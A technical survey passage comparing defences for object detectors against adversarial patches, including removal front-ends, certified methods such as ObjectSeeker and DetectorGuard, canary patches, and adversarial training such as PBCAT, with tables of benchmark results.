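A defence can also appear "relatively robust" because its score was already low. In the benchmark, DIFFender's mean person AP was 56.23% against attackers who ignored it, the lowest of the nine front-ends. NAPGuard starts at 75.94%, so it could lose almost 20 points to an adaptive attacker and still match DIFFender's starting score. The score under adaptive attack is therefore more important for choosing a defence than the size of the drop.

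### Whether hiding the telltale property weakens the patch

There is a more principled argument for defences such as Jedi and Z-mask. They look for a property, high entropy or unusually strong activations, that may be part of what makes a patch work. An attacker can suppress the property to escape the locator, but the patch should then do less harm. If $s(P)$ measures the property and $\tau$ is the level that the locator tolerates, then

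$$\max_{P:\,s(P)\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(P)\ \le\ \max_{P}\ \mathcal{L}(P).$$

Restricting an attacker to patches that evade the removal step can't make the attack stronger, but it may not make it weaker either. Any loss in strength should be larger for Z-mask than for Jedi, because a patch influences the detector through its activations, which Z-mask checks. Even so, many moderately raised activations might have the same effect as a few extreme ones. Jedi checks entropy, which is less closely tied to harm. Entropy depends on how often each grey level occurs, not on how the pixels are arranged, so a bold pattern in a few colours can have low entropy.

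Naturalistic patches offer some support for the argument. Constraining a patch to look like a dog makes it much weaker: without a defence, the GAN-generated dogs lowered person AP by 19 points in the benchmark, compared with 56 for T-SEA. The results for LGS are evidence against the argument. Dense edges are also typical of patches, yet the adaptive attack brought LGS to within 1.5 points of having no defence, possibly because LGS only darkens the edges and much of the patch still reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues' version of LGS fills the marked area completely, so the attacker can't use what is left of the patch there.

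Feng and colleagues test the argument more directly, on images from a driving simulator. Their front-end combines three checks. One blacks out rectangles full of fine detail, using a depth map to spare the edges of real objects. Another blacks out pixels surrounded by many different bright hues. The last replaces any colour that is rare in the training images with the nearest common one. Feng and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks. Both interrupt the patch's fine detail, and both restrict its colours when a colour check is active, one to shades of grey and the other to muted colours. The undefended detector had an mAP of 44.67% on clean images and 19.33% under attack. The table gives mAP (%) with the front-end:

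| Checks in use | Attack that ignores them | Grey patch | Muted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 33.67 | 31.33 | 18.33 |
| Fine detail and hues | 44.33 | 36.67 | 44.67 |
| All three | 44.33 | 38.00 | 43.33 |

(In the first row no colour check is active, so both adaptive patches keep their full colours.)

When the front-end checked only for fine detail, the better adaptive attack hid that property and still did as much damage as an attack on the undefended detector. With the colour checks added, the best patch left mAP at about 37% to 38%, so hiding several properties at once seemed to weaken it. This suggests that a front-end is harder to evade when it checks for several unrelated properties.

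The attacker may not have found the best patch, though. Grey is an extremely muted colour, so the second attack should have been able to find something at least as harmful as the grey patch. It did much less harm, which suggests that the search failed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist, such as ones that build the checks into the loss instead of correcting the patch after each step.

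The damage in this experiment was also almost entirely false boxes. Without a defence, the attack raised their number from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, while the detector still found about 52% of real objects. Shades of grey might weaken a patch by a larger or smaller amount if it has to hide a pedestrian.

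## Defences that do not depend on finding the patch

A removal front-end protects the detector only as long as its locator works. Even SAC's guarantee requires a segmenter mask that is close to the true one, which a defender can't check during an attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a stated property of the output. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard are certified defences for object detectors. Both rely on evidence from pixels that the patch can't affect, without trying to find the patch.

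### Masking one side of a line

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov et al., 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, it masks each side in turn, then runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 resulting images. Any line that doesn't cross the patch has the whole patch on one side, so one of its two masks removes the patch completely. The method doesn't require knowing which mask that is, or the patch's size, shape or position.

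The detector still has to recognise the object from what remains. Suppose a person 100 pixels wide and 250 tall stands in a 416 × 416 image, with a 42 × 42 patch (about 1% of the image) centred on their body. The lines are 14 pixels apart. The best vertical line leaves a strip of the person at most 29 pixels wide, which may be too little to recognise. The best horizontal line leaves at least 90 pixels of the person above the patch, enough to include the head and shoulders.

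### Pooling the boxes

An object may appear in dozens of masked images, each of which can produce a box around a different part of it. ObjectSeeker therefore also runs the detector on the unmasked image, and deletes any box from a masked image if more than 60% of that box's area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. IoU would be a poor test here because a box around the left 40% of a motorbike has an IoU of only 0.4 with a box around the whole motorbike, even though it lies entirely inside.

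ObjectSeeker then groups the remaining masked boxes that overlap heavily and merges each group into one box. On a clean image, the base boxes remove most of the masked boxes, so the output is close to the ordinary detector's. If a patch hides an object in the unmasked image, there may be no base box to remove that object's masked boxes, so they remain.

### What ObjectSeeker certifies

An attacker who knows these rules can manipulate the base boxes and the boxes from any masked image that still shows part of the patch. But if a mask covers the whole patch, the masked image is the same as it would be without the patch, whatever the patch looks like. The detector therefore outputs the same boxes, and Xiang and colleagues can compute them from the clean image without running an attack.

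The attacker's remaining option is to create a base box that deletes a good masked box. Let $b_m$ be the masked box, $b_{gt}$ the object's true box, $|b|$ the area of a box and $\tau = 0.6$ the deletion threshold. To delete $b_m$, a base box must cover more than $\tau|b_m|$ of it. At worst, this includes all of $b_m$ that lies outside the object, an area of $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$. The rest must lie on the object. ObjectSeeker is therefore certain to output a box that covers more than a share $T$ of the object if

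$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T.$$

For example, if the object's box has an area of 10,000 pixels and the masked box has 5,000, 500 of them outside the object, the left-hand side is (3,000 − 500)/10,000 = 0.25. If the masked box is kept, it covers 45% of the object. If a base box deletes it, that base box covers more than 25% of the object. Merging boxes can only increase the coverage.

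To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check every patch position that the threat model allows. For each position, at least one mask that covers the patch must give a box that meets the condition.

Their main results use $T = 0$, so the certificate guarantees only that some box of the correct class will overlap the object, however slightly. A "person" box over the whole image would satisfy it. In a crowd, a neighbour's box could too, and that box might cover enough of the hidden person's masked box to delete it, leaving one box for two people. The certificate also doesn't cover appearing attacks, since it doesn't limit how many false boxes a patch can add.

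Checking the condition requires the true box and the patch's size and shape, so the check can only be used for evaluation on labelled images. ObjectSeeker cannot identify which objects the guarantee covers in a new image.

### DetectorGuard's alarm

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside an ordinary detector. This network estimates where objects are without drawing boxes, and its design limits how much a patch can change the estimate.

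DetectorGuard limits a patch's effect in two ways. First, its network extracts features from small receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. A patch $p$ pixels wide can therefore affect at most $\lceil (p + 33 - 1)/8 \rceil$ features in each direction. For a 32 × 32 patch this is 8, so the patch affects at most 64 of the 2,304 features extracted from a 416 × 416 image. Second, DetectorGuard sets all negative class scores to zero, so the patch can remove evidence for an object but can't cancel evidence from features it doesn't affect.

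DetectorGuard adds up the scores within a sliding window and marks the places where the total is high. It then removes the marks that fall inside the ordinary detector's boxes. If a large cluster of marks remains, DetectorGuard raises an alarm and outputs no boxes. Otherwise it returns the ordinary detector's boxes unchanged.

For the proof, Xiang and Mittal set every score that the patch can reach to zero and check whether the object still has a large enough cluster. If it does for every allowed patch position, any attack on that object produces either a box over part of it or an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover the object's class.

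DetectorGuard keeps a box reported by the detector even when the second network finds no object there. This protects accuracy on clean images, because the second network misses many objects. It also lets false boxes through, so the basic design gives little protection against appearing attacks. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a separate robust classifier.

### How many objects the certificates cover

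Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with YOLOR, a one-pass detector, against a hiding attack with one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds so that recall on clean images was 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO. Certified recall is the percentage of all true objects that have a certificate. A patch is "far" from an object if the gap between them is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "overlapping" if it covers any part of the object's box.

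| Dataset | Defence | Clean AP@0.5 | Certified recall, far | Close | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | None | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | None | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

ObjectSeeker covers more objects in every column, and its certificates include the class. The last column, where the patch overlaps the object, matters most for a patch that someone wears or carries. It also applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, because overlapping positions are the hardest to defend. Against such an attacker, ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than one object in five on VOC.

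Part of the reason is that a patch can cover a small object completely. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch. Certified recall for patches that overlap an object also falls as the patch grows or as $T$ rises. It hardly changes for patches elsewhere, even when the patch covers 10% of the image.

A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees a box with an IoU above 0.5, which rules out the oversized boxes that the main certificate allows. But it works only for distant patches, where it certifies 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

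DetectorGuard's original tests used one 32 × 32 patch on a 416 × 416 image, about 0.6% of the image's area. With YOLOv4, certified recall on VOC was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for close ones and 7.5% for patches over it. On COCO, the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. Clean AP fell by half a point or less on both datasets. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised certified recall for far patches on VOC only to 28.6%, so the main weakness is the second network.

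### Cost and the number of patches

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, once for each mask and once without a mask. The runs are independent, and Xiang and colleagues report that eight GPUs make ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster. With further optimisations, it reaches 25 images a second on VOC. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector on one GPU, and hardly any longer on two.

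ObjectSeeker's usual masks can fail against two patches, because a mask that removes one may leave the other visible. Xiang and colleagues therefore combine masks in pairs. The default 120 masks give 7,140 pairs, and three patches would require 280,840 combinations, although some are duplicates or blank the whole image. Their own test started from only 40 masks and used 200 VOC images and a small sample of the possible patch positions. Against two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for overlapping ones.

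Zheng and colleagues consider this exponential growth a significant barrier to using ObjectSeeker and attribute it to going through every possible patch location. Only the certification does that, but the running defence goes through combinations of masks, whose number also grows exponentially.

DetectorGuard needs the same amount of computation to run regardless of the number of patches. Proving its robustness takes much more computation with multiple patches, since two 32 × 32 patches have more than ten billion possible pairs of positions. On a sample of these pairs from 50 VOC images, with the hypothetical perfect detector, adding a second patch left certified recall at 27.3% for patches far from the object but cut it from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches over the object.

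### Comparison with empirical defences

An empirical defence has test results but no proof to support it. Zheng and colleagues compared defences with and without proofs against T-SEA patches. The table gives person AP@0.5 (%) by detector and number of patches in the scene.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one | YOLOv3, two | Faster R-CNN, one | Faster R-CNN, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 | 41.04 |
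| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 | 83.57 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 84.74 | 81.31 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 | 70.04 |

NutNet and PAD are well ahead, but these scores are averages under one attack. Like SAC's score under adaptive attack, NutNet's 87.42% is only an upper limit on its performance against the worst patch. ObjectSeeker's certified recall is a lower limit that holds for every patch in the threat model. Objects without a certificate may still be detected, since the attacker may not find a patch that hides them. These two figures don't show which defence would do better against the best real attacker.

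AP also measures something the certificates don't guarantee. A box around a person's head and shoulders can satisfy ObjectSeeker's guarantee, but AP@0.5 counts it as an error if its IoU with the whole person is below 0.5. DetectorGuard's 68.50% is even harder to interpret, because the defence never adds boxes to the ordinary detector's output. If an alarm counted as no detection, it is hard to see how AP could more than double, so the score presumably gives some credit for alarms.

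### Placing known objects in the image

A defence can also test whether something is interfering with the detector, without locating the patch. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding "defensive patches" to the image. One type, the canary, is a picture of an object that rarely appears in the scene, such as a zebra. If the detector misses the zebra, the defence raises an alarm.

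The defence first runs the detector and looks for boxes that score too low to count as detections but aren't negligible, which in YOLOv2 means an objectness score between 0.05 and 0.5. Such a box may belong to a person hidden by a patch. The defence pastes a canary at the centre of the box or 30 pixels to one side, then runs the detector again.

An ordinary zebra picture might survive next to an adversarial patch, so the canary needs training to make it fragile. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ as the losses for detecting the canary in clean and attacked images, training minimises

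$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

with $\lambda_c > 1$ so that the canary doesn't become too fragile to detect in clean images. The second type, the woodpecker, has the opposite purpose. Its training makes it counteract the adversarial patch, and the defence raises an alarm if a new person appears once the woodpecker is in place.

The defence requires no change to the detector and takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Feng and colleagues trained the defensive patches on examples from one attack and report that the patches also work against attacks not used in training. However, the defence works only if the detector still gives the hidden person at least a weak score. If no box scores above 0.05, the defence adds no canary and treats the image as clean, so an attacker who can push every score that low avoids the test.

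The defence chooses the canary's object and position at random to make adaptive attacks harder. The attacker may know every possible canary but not which one the defence will use. In tests on 688 images, attackers with full knowledge of the defence couldn't completely bypass it, even when it used only two restricted forms of randomisation. A patch that beats most of the canaries doesn't count as a complete bypass, but it would still be dangerous in a single photograph. It is less dangerous in video, where the defence can draw a new canary for each frame. A patch that beats 80% of the canaries then has only an 11% chance of getting through ten frames without an alarm.

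### An alarm or a corrected detection

DetectorGuard and the defensive patches raise an alarm, while ObjectSeeker is designed to return the missing box. Xiang and colleagues show that the two guarantees are equivalent when the certificate requires only that a box of the right class covers part of the object. A defence that raises an alarm could instead output one image-sized box for every class. A box of the right class would then cover each object, which would satisfy the certificate without showing where the object is.

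The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. An alarm is less useful to a vehicle without a driver, which still has to locate pedestrians. Anyone with a patch could also trigger alarms to make the vehicle stop. For a guard watching a camera feed, an alarm may be better than a corrected box, because it reveals that somebody is attempting an attack.

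With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images. At the VOC rate, a camera recording 25 frames a second would average one false alarm every second, so an operator would need some rule for combining results across frames before acting on an alarm. ObjectSeeker's mistakes on clean images are extra boxes, which lowered its AP on VOC by 1.4 points but don't interrupt the system.

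## Patch removal compared with adversarial training of the detector

Like the certified defences, adversarial training works without locating the patch. The developer attacks the detector during training and adjusts its weights so that it outputs the correct boxes while the patch is still in the image. This gives no proof of robustness, so its effectiveness has to be judged by testing, and test results differ on whether it works better than patch removal.

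### Tolerating a patch instead of removing it

Let $h_\theta$ be the detector with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\Big[\max_P\ \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the usual patch attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the detector on the attacked images. A removal front-end instead keeps the detector's weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the image.

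Adversarial training optimises the detector only for correct boxes, so the detector doesn't have to recognise a patch or find its edges. Unlike patch removal, it can't mistakenly erase a pedestrian from the image, and the detector can still use any of the scene visible through a faint patch. But every patch pixel enters the network, and the same weights have to work on both clean and attacked images, which can lower accuracy on the clean ones.

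An adversarially trained detector is also easier to test than a patch-removal defence. Adversarial training adds no threshold or random step that blocks the gradient, so an attacker can optimise a patch against the detector directly.

If the training patches always sit at the same place on a person, though, the detector can learn a shortcut and predict the person's box from the patch. *PBCAT* therefore describes choosing a random position for the patch within each box. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, put patches on only a quarter of the people in their training images. They warn that with too many patches, the detector may treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

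### The comparison in the SAC experiments

Liu and colleagues compared SAC with a Faster R-CNN that they had adversarially trained on patches. The table gives mAP@0.5 (%) on clean images and under adaptive attack, by patch size in pixels.

| Defence | COCO, clean | 75 × 75 | 100 × 100 | 125 × 125 | xView, clean | 50 × 50 | 75 × 75 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
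| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 23.3 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 23.5 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

Against 100 × 100 patches on COCO, adversarial training gained 4.2 points over no defence, while SAC gained 29.6. Adversarial training also cost 8.8 points on clean images. If the scores on patched and clean images are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, adversarial training beats having no defence only when more than about two thirds of the images contain a patch.

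Liu and colleagues call adversarial training the most robust of the defences they compared with SAC, but on COCO it beat JPEG compression by less than a point and reduced clean accuracy far more. On xView, it did worse than JPEG compression at the two larger patch sizes. Retraining the whole detector should work better than applying a simple image filter, so either adversarial training is poorly suited to patches or this version of it was poor.

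Adversarial training didn't help on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches either. Targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often against the adversarially trained detector than against the undefended one, though this is weak evidence of harm because one more success among the 138 photographs would raise the rate by 0.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that APRICOT's photographs differ too much from the COCO images used in training. SAC cut the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, but its segmenter, unlike the detector, had been trained on APRICOT.

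### What the comparison cost

Ten epochs of adversarial training on COCO took 3,200 GPU-hours (32 hours per epoch on ten GPUs), compared with about 83 for training SAC's segmenter. On xView, the figures were about 1,200 and 43.

The figures for SAC leave out the time to generate the segmenter's 55,000 attacked images, which can be roughly estimated from the speed of adversarial training. That training ran roughly 11,000 attack steps per GPU-hour, based on 30 steps per epoch for each of COCO's approximately 118,000 training images. At that speed, generating the segmenter's images would take about 150 GPU-hours with 30 steps per image, or about 1,000 with the 200 steps that Liu and colleagues used in their tests. Adversarial training would then take about 14 times as many GPU-hours as SAC in the first case and 3 times as many in the second, instead of the 39 times that the stated training hours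 suggest.

A developer can train SAC's segmenter once and use it with several detectors, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each detector.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarially trained detectors might have done better with longer training or better settings, but they say that trying this would have taken too much computation.

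The detector was also trained against a weaker attack than the one used in the test, with 30 steps of size 0.067 instead of 200 steps of size 0.01. Both attacks can change a pixel value by the same total amount, but smaller steps allow finer adjustments. SAC's self adversarial training used the same 200 small steps as the test. Training the detector on COCO with the 200-step attack would have taken about 21,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,200.

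According to *PBCAT*, adversarial training of a detector succeeds only if the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, has already had adversarial training on a large set of images. Liu and colleagues started from a detector trained on clean images, which may also have put their adversarially trained detector at a disadvantage.

SAC also benefited because shape completion assumed a square patch and its list of possible sizes included every size in the test. This explains little of SAC's lead on COCO, because the segmenter scored 40.5% against 100 × 100 patches even without shape completion. On xView, SAC would still have led without shape completion, but by 15.4% to 7.2% instead of 22.1% to 7.2%.

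The comparison therefore shows only that training a small segmenter worked much better than retraining the detector when computation was limited and the patches were conspicuous squares. It provides little evidence of how well adversarial training can work.

### Training against patches that keep changing

Adversarial training against universal patches requires especially heavy computation. The best universal patch depends on the detector's weights, which change at every training step, and finding it takes many passes over many images. A developer who computes patches once and reuses them may end up with a detector that resists only those patches.

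Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, proposed keeping a collection of patches and updating it throughout training. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose a stored patch $\Xi$. If the developer tries several, keep the one that causes the largest error.
2. Improve it with a few gradient steps to get a stronger patch $\xi$.
3. Train the model on an image containing $\xi$, with the correct label.
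4. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one:

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi.$$

Metzen and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$ in their experiments, so the stored patch moves a quarter of the way. It therefore becomes a good starting point for attacking the current model, rather than a patch that follows the gradient from one batch of images. To keep the patches different from one another, they gave each its own step size and a target class.

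One test of meta adversarial training used a traffic-light detector based on YOLOv3, with 64 × 64 patches covering 0.45% of the image. Without a defence, the patches cut mAP from 41% to 9%. Universal adversarial training, an earlier method that maintains one patch and updates it with a single gradient step, kept mAP at 26%. Meta adversarial training reached 35%, or 38% when the stored patches started as crops from real images. Clean mAP stayed at 41%, although recall fell from 47% to 45%.

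Most of the remaining damage was false detections. Patches optimised against the defended detector often looked like traffic lights, and the detector reported lights at or near them. Metzen and colleagues focused mainly on patches placed beside an object, which leave it fully visible, so these results don't show how well the method would protect a person holding a patch.

Their experiments with image classification also show that adversarial training can look better than it is. Universal adversarial training kept accuracy at 41% when the attacker optimised patches from random noise, but accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker started from a crop of a real image. Meta adversarial training kept accuracy at 53% or higher under every attack they tried. Even if the attacker has full gradients, a test is unreliable when every attack starts from the same kind of patch.

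Bayer and colleagues tested training a detector on fixed patches. They attacked a YOLOv10 detector, trained it on the resulting patches, attacked the new detector, and repeated this for five rounds. In the simplest version, each detector trained on only the latest patch. Averaged over all pairs of detectors and patches, AP was still about 10 points lower with the patches than with plain grey squares in their place. Their AP averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. AP on clean images stayed between 58% and 59%.

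Training on three patches per round helped, but a detector trained only on the latest three tended to do worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this. Even then, Bayer and colleagues found that new patches continued to lower AP, and they conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their evidence supports this for training on a small, fixed set of patches, but they didn't test training that updates the perturbation at every step.

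### PBCAT's patches and whole-image noise

PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, does update its perturbations at every step. It trains on two at once: a fairly strong one in part of each object, and a faint one over the whole image. In the notation of *PBCAT*, the total change to an image is

$$\delta = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\ x) + \delta_g,$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, $M$ is a mask that selects parts of the patch, and $\delta_g$ is the whole-image noise. Patch pixels can change by up to 64/255 of the full range, and other pixels by up to 4/255.

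PBCAT gives each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, placed at random near the middle of its box. The patch's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal, so a person with a box 100 pixels wide and 250 tall gets a patch about 76 pixels across. PBCAT divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid, measures how strongly each cell affects the detector's loss, and keeps the half of the cells that affect it most. The strong perturbation therefore covers about 12% of this person's box, in scattered pieces.

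Ordinary adversarial training takes many gradient steps to build an attack and then one to update the weights. PBCAT reduces this computation by using a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. It updates the two together and repeats each batch eight times. The patch step is 8/255, so eight repeats are just enough to reach the limit of 64/255.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight GPUs, or 352 GPU-hours. This is about a ninth of the GPU-hours used for adversarial training in the SAC experiments, but the PBCAT team used newer GPUs. The total also excludes adversarial training of the backbone, because the team used a published model for that part.

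### PBCAT against removal defences

*PBCAT* compares the method with several removal defences under adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. One attack is the patch by Thys and colleagues. The other two cover the clothes of rendered people in photographed scenes, one with a repeating texture and the other with a camouflage pattern. The table gives person AP@0.5 in per cent. "Noise training" is adversarial training with faint noise over the whole image and no patches.

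| Defence | Thys and colleagues' patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage | Clean photographs | Clean rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 86.4 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| PatchZero | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 96.2 | 79.4 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 81.1 |
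| Ad-YOLO (on Faster R-CNN) | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Noise training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 95.4 | 92.5 |

PBCAT did best against all three attacks and lowered the score on clean photographs by 0.8 points. None of the removal defences reached 5% against the clothing textures. Noise training did far better on these textures, even though it involves no patches or clothing.

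The ranking on the ordinary patch is less certain. The PBCAT team ran SAC and NAPGuard with their published weights, so both may have scored lower because the patches were unfamiliar, and rebuilt PatchZero and Ad-YOLO from the descriptions in their papers. The PBCAT paper also has some inconsistencies. It describes SAC as the best defence without adversarial training but reports a higher score for Jedi, and it gives PBCAT's score on the repeating texture as 60.2% in the main comparison and 63.3% in the test of PBCAT's components.

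That component test helps explain why earlier adversarial training did poorly. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4% against the patch by Thys and colleagues, slightly below the undefended detector, and less than 2% on both textures. Adding whole-image noise raised the patch score to 72.8% and the texture scores to 24.9% and 19.5%. Selecting the most influential cells raised the texture scores to 63.3% and 56.4%. Choosing half of the cells at random instead gave only 14.2% on the repeating texture.

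Training on larger patches could not replace the noise. With a coarser grid of 16 cells, doubling the patch's side length lowered the score on the repeating texture from 50.8% to 24.6%. The PBCAT team suggest that a large, strong perturbation destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it, while faint noise covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

The scores depend heavily on settings such as the share of cells kept. Against the ordinary patch, keeping the top 30% of cells gave 51.3%, keeping the top 50% gave 77.6%, and keeping the top 70% gave 63.0%. These tests used the same three attacks as the main comparison, so the chosen settings may work better against those attacks than against new ones.

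Results also varied by detector. On FCOS, a one-pass detector, PBCAT raised AP against the ordinary patch from 53.9% to only 58.0%, and noise training lowered it to 29.9%. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised AP against the ordinary patch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AP against the repeating texture reached only 16.8%.

PBCAT doesn't compare adversarial training with SAC on the test that SAC's designers used. Its closest experiment put an image-specific patch on each COCO object. PBCAT raised AP@0.5 over all classes from 18.4% to 37.8%, but the experiment included no removal defences. The team also left out meta adversarial training, which they describe as a method for classifiers that would take substantial resources to adapt, although Metzen and colleagues had already applied it to traffic-light detection.

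### Removal in front of an adversarially trained detector

A system can use both approaches, with a front-end removing what it finds and the detector tolerating what remains. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* tests this by placing several existing front-ends, and a new one called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), before a detector trained with noise.

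ASD looks for strong detail at several scales. It converts the image to grey and applies a wavelet transform, which repeatedly splits an image into a half-size average and the detail that the average loses. Three levels measure differences within blocks 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. ASD marks areas whose detail exceeds a threshold at any level and blurs them instead of turning them black. Masks from the coarser levels can erase the outlines of small people, so ASD runs the detector with zero, one, two and three levels and merges the boxes.

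The table gives person AP@0.5 (%) for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack. Every row uses the detector with noise training.

| Front-end | Clean | Thys and colleagues' patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| SAC | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| Jedi | 91.16 | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| LGS | 95.04 | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 | 44.10 |
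| NAPGuard | 96.07 | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| ASD | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

NAPGuard added about 27 points on each of the two patches but nothing useful on the clothing textures. SAC didn't help at all. Its score against the patch by Thys and colleagues matched the score without a front-end to two decimal places, so its segmenter probably marked almost nothing. The attack on SAC crudely treated the whole front-end as if it returned the image unchanged, so SAC evidently failed without a carefully designed adaptive attack.

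The T-shirt patch covers more of the person than the patch by Thys and colleagues. It reduced AP to under 10% when the detector had noise training alone, and several front-ends recovered much of the loss. Removal therefore seems to help an adversarially trained detector most when patches are large and conspicuous.

ASD and adversarial training also worked better together than separately. With an ordinary detector, the most effective of three attacks designed against ASD reduced AP to 58.78%. This attack kept the patch's pixel values within a narrow range so that ASD would not detect the patch. With the adversarially trained detector, the same attack reduced AP only to 92.71%. Another of the three attacks was the most effective against that detector, reducing AP to 88.00%.

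The explanation offered for this is that an attacker who evades the wavelet check has to use small pixel changes, which noise training covers. The supporting proof shows only the converse, that small changes produce little detail. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the detail at level $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. But large changes can also produce little detail. A patch made of flat 8 × 8 squares lined up with the wavelet blocks has no detail at any of the three levels, however bright the squares are. Neither does a pattern of different colours that all convert to the same grey. One of the three attacks penalised wavelet detail and could in principle have found such patterns. That attack left AP at 88.00%, so the patterns may be hard to exploit, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

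Noise training scored almost the same in these tests as in PBCAT's, which allows a rough comparison between ASD and PBCAT. ASD with noise training did about 10 points better than PBCAT against the ordinary patch and the repeating texture, but about two points worse against camouflage. ASD runs the detector four times per image, compared with once for PBCAT.

### Where each approach has the advantage

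Adversarial training has the clearer advantage against textures that cover all of a person's clothes, because removing the texture would erase most of the person too. ASD partly avoids this problem because blurring can suppress a pattern while leaving the person's outline.

Adversarial training is also the better defence against faint perturbations of the whole image. The detector with noise training kept an AP above 93% under two such attacks. A locator has no useful region to mark, because every pixel is part of the attack. However, the attacker needs access to the image file, so these attacks matter less for a camera that faces printed patches.

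Unfamiliar patches are difficult for both patch removal and adversarial training, but a detector trained with PBCAT handled them well. Naturalistic patches made against an undefended Faster R-CNN lowered its AP to 54.4%, while the PBCAT-trained version scored 86.3% on the same patches. This tests unfamiliar patterns, not an adaptive attack, because the attacker hadn't optimised the patches against PBCAT. Bayer and colleagues found that training on a few fixed patches gives much less protection. Lee and colleagues say that varied patch placement is also a difficulty for adversarial training.

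Removal is more practical when the owner can't retrain the detector, for example because its weights are unavailable. Popular YOLO models are particularly hard to train adversarially, because their backbones are custom-built and the PBCAT team found no adversarially trained versions to start from. For the ASD experiments, the researchers replaced YOLOv8's backbone with a more common one, because training the original severely reduced either clean accuracy or robustness. The resulting detector had a clean AP of only 66.25% on Inria's pedestrians, compared with 95.96% for Faster R-CNN.

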